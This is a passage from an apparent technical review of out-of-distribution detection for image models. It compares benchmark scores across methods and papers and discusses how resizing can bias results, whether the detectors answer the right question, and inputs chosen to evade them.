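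| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| VOS | 0.877 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| CIDER | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| NPOS | 0.898 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

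VOS performs almost the same as the energy score, and on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 it ranked eighth among the ten methods that change classifier training without using real outliers. NPOS beat every plain classifier score on far-OOD data for ImageNet-200, but on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 it did worse than the largest class probability, which needs no extra training. The large improvement over VOS reported in the NPOS paper therefore does not extend to these near-OOD tests.

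OpenGAN, which uses a GAN's discriminator to recognise OOD inputs, did worse still. It scored 0.537 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.077 between runs.

Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every benchmark. On near-OOD data, the distance to the nearest training features was the best plain score for CIFAR-10, at 0.906. With all of ImageNet as ID data, it scored 0.711, below the 0.760 of the largest class probability. ASH, which simplifies the network's activations before computing the energy, was the best plain score for ImageNet, at 0.782, but scored 0.753 for CIFAR-10. VOS and NPOS have no results on the full ImageNet because the team lacked the computing resources to train them.

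Ordinary changes to training can improve detection more than synthetic outliers do. AugMix, which was not designed for OOD detection, trains the classifier on blends of altered copies of each image. It raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on the full ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, a larger gain than VOS ever achieved over energy in this benchmark.

Researchers were still using the benchmark in late 2025. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the same ImageNet-200 averages for the older scores. Its own method ranked in the top four on four of the six OOD datasets for CIFAR-100, so there was still no overall winner.

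DUO can be placed roughly on the same scale because Javid and colleagues also tested it on the datasets in OpenOOD's near-OOD groups for CIFAR. Averaged in the same way, DUO scores 0.914 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 0.756 with CIFAR-100, while an ordinary classifier's largest class probability scores 0.880 and 0.803. DUO, which uses no labels, therefore scores higher than the classifier when there are ten classes but lower when there are a hundred. The two studies selected and prepared their images differently, so small differences between these figures mean little.

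### How resizing can decide a result

Image sizes often differ between datasets, so a test must either enlarge the smaller images or shrink the larger ones. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Heng and colleagues tried both with DiffPath on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, and got an AUROC of 0.999 when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images.

Enlarging an image cannot add detail, so the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures were blurry while the faces stayed sharp. A detector could separate them by sharpness alone. In the simplest case, doubling an image's width by repeating each pixel makes at least half of the neighbouring pairs in each row identical. A program that counted identical neighbours could separate the two datasets almost perfectly without any information about faces, animals or vehicles.

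Bomatter and colleagues therefore shrink the larger images in all their tests. This avoids the blur, but shrinking may leave its own traces. In the near-OOD tests by Javid and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, DiffPath scored 0.993 against Tiny ImageNet, whose 64-pixel-wide images are shrunk, and 0.554 against CIFAR-100, whose images need no resizing. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it scored 0.995 against Tiny ImageNet and 0.475 against CIFAR-10. All three datasets show everyday objects, so resizing is a likelier explanation for these gaps than content. If so, it may also have helped DUO, which scored 0.952 on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet and 0.876 against CIFAR-100.

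### The same method in different papers

Published scores for one method on one pair of datasets can differ widely. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN:

| Method | Another study | The 12-pair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.064 | 0.545 |
| WAIC | 0.332 | 0.760 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.714 |
| DoSE | 0.964 | 0.752 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.821 |

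The other figures for WAIC and typicality come from Bomatter and colleagues, who used continuous flows, whereas Javid and colleagues used Glow. WAIC relies on disagreement between models, and disagreement between the continuous flows was about the same on CIFAR-10 as on SVHN. But a change of model family cannot explain the difference between the two DoSE scores, because Graham and colleagues, who reported the 0.964, also used Glow. Graham and colleagues proposed DDPM-OOD, and Liu and colleagues proposed LMD. Both methods did better in their designers' own tests.

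The results differ most for diffusion likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues computed it by following the model's differential equation and got 0.064 on this pair and 0.996 with the datasets swapped. In the 12-pair comparison, the corresponding scores were 0.545 and 0.635. The comparison may have used the bound from the training objective instead, since Shoushtari and colleagues motivate likelihood scores by that bound, and this could explain the difference. The average of 0.584 may therefore be weak evidence about likelihoods computed from the differential equation.

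Several of these differences are larger than DUO's 0.059 lead over EigenScore, so ranking detectors by figures from separate papers is risky. SITN, for example, is not in the 12-pair table. On the six pairs that both studies cover, SITN averaged 0.916 in the tests by Bomatter and colleagues and DUO averaged 0.975 in its own paper, which is too weak a basis for calling DUO the better detector.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

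Even on a fair benchmark, a score can do well for the wrong reason. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Distances between its features measure how unusual an input is in the respects the classifier learned, and its class probabilities measure how hard it is to choose between the known classes, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

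One experiment illustrates the problem with features. A network trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then tested on dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped in its feature space. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

A classifier can be uncertain about ID images and confident about OOD ones. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be uncertain about them even though they are ID. Scores based on class outputs separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident that striped textures belonged to a known class. Using the largest class probability as the score gave an average FPR95 of 66.5% over 14 networks and three OOD datasets.

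Li and colleagues tried to estimate the error that no feature-based detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, which gives it information that a real detector lacks. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features.

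A second source of error was the many feature directions that do not help detection. Using only the most informative directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But finding these directions requires OOD data, and directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

The objection also applies to training on outliers, because the classifier can still only choose among the known classes. In their tests, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered or newly collected images of the known classes. OpenOOD's standard tests would not reveal this drop, since accuracy on their unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%. The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" version that counts altered images of known classes as in-distribution,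 and Zhang and colleagues found it much harder for every current approach.

The criticism also applies to generative models. Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, the OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly gives an AUROC of 0.855 when likelihood is the score. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes the fit worse but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value, because the likelihood then falls as the input increases.

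Likelihood can also depend on distinctions that do not matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model of the breeds then makes every dog look more unusual than every cat, which does not help a user detect other animals. They also found that the training loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting textures, because the model often reconstructed them accurately.

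The Gaussian example shows that the best score depends on the OOD data, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in general. Moving the model to the left helps only because the OOD data lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.079. A detector therefore cannot estimate the probability that an input is OOD without some assumption about what OOD inputs look like, but these examples do not show that the detectors are useless.

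Likelihood-ratio methods make such an assumption explicitly, by using a background model in place of the OOD data, and they estimate the quantity that Li and colleagues want. Training a classifier with an extra class for "anything else" also addresses the right question, but only for the kinds of examples that class covers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice.

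Some of their own results show that better features also reduce the mismatch. With the largest class output as the score, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network. They found that a worse-fitting Gaussian model of ResNet-50 features detected OOD images better, whereas Ding and colleagues found the opposite with diffusion models of DINOv2 features. Whether fitting the ID data better hurts OOD detection therefore depends on the features and the model.

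### Inputs chosen to pass a detector

The 12-pair comparison and OpenOOD's tests use images that nobody designed to get past a detector. AUROC averages over such images, so a detector with a high AUROC can still fail badly on an input chosen to defeat it. Small, carefully computed changes to an image can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. Likelihood, reconstruction error and energy also come from neural networks, so there is little reason to expect them to be immune.

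Fooling a detector does not always require carefully computed changes. Lowering a photograph's contrast raises its likelihood under Glow, and a latent code of all ones passes the typicality test.

Combining several checks, as SITN does, excludes some of these inputs but not all. SITN's statistical guarantee limits only how often the detector flags ordinary ID inputs, so it does not rule out the rest. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for wrongly accepted inputs when using autoencoders. This makes sense for other detectors too, although finding none does not prove that none exist.
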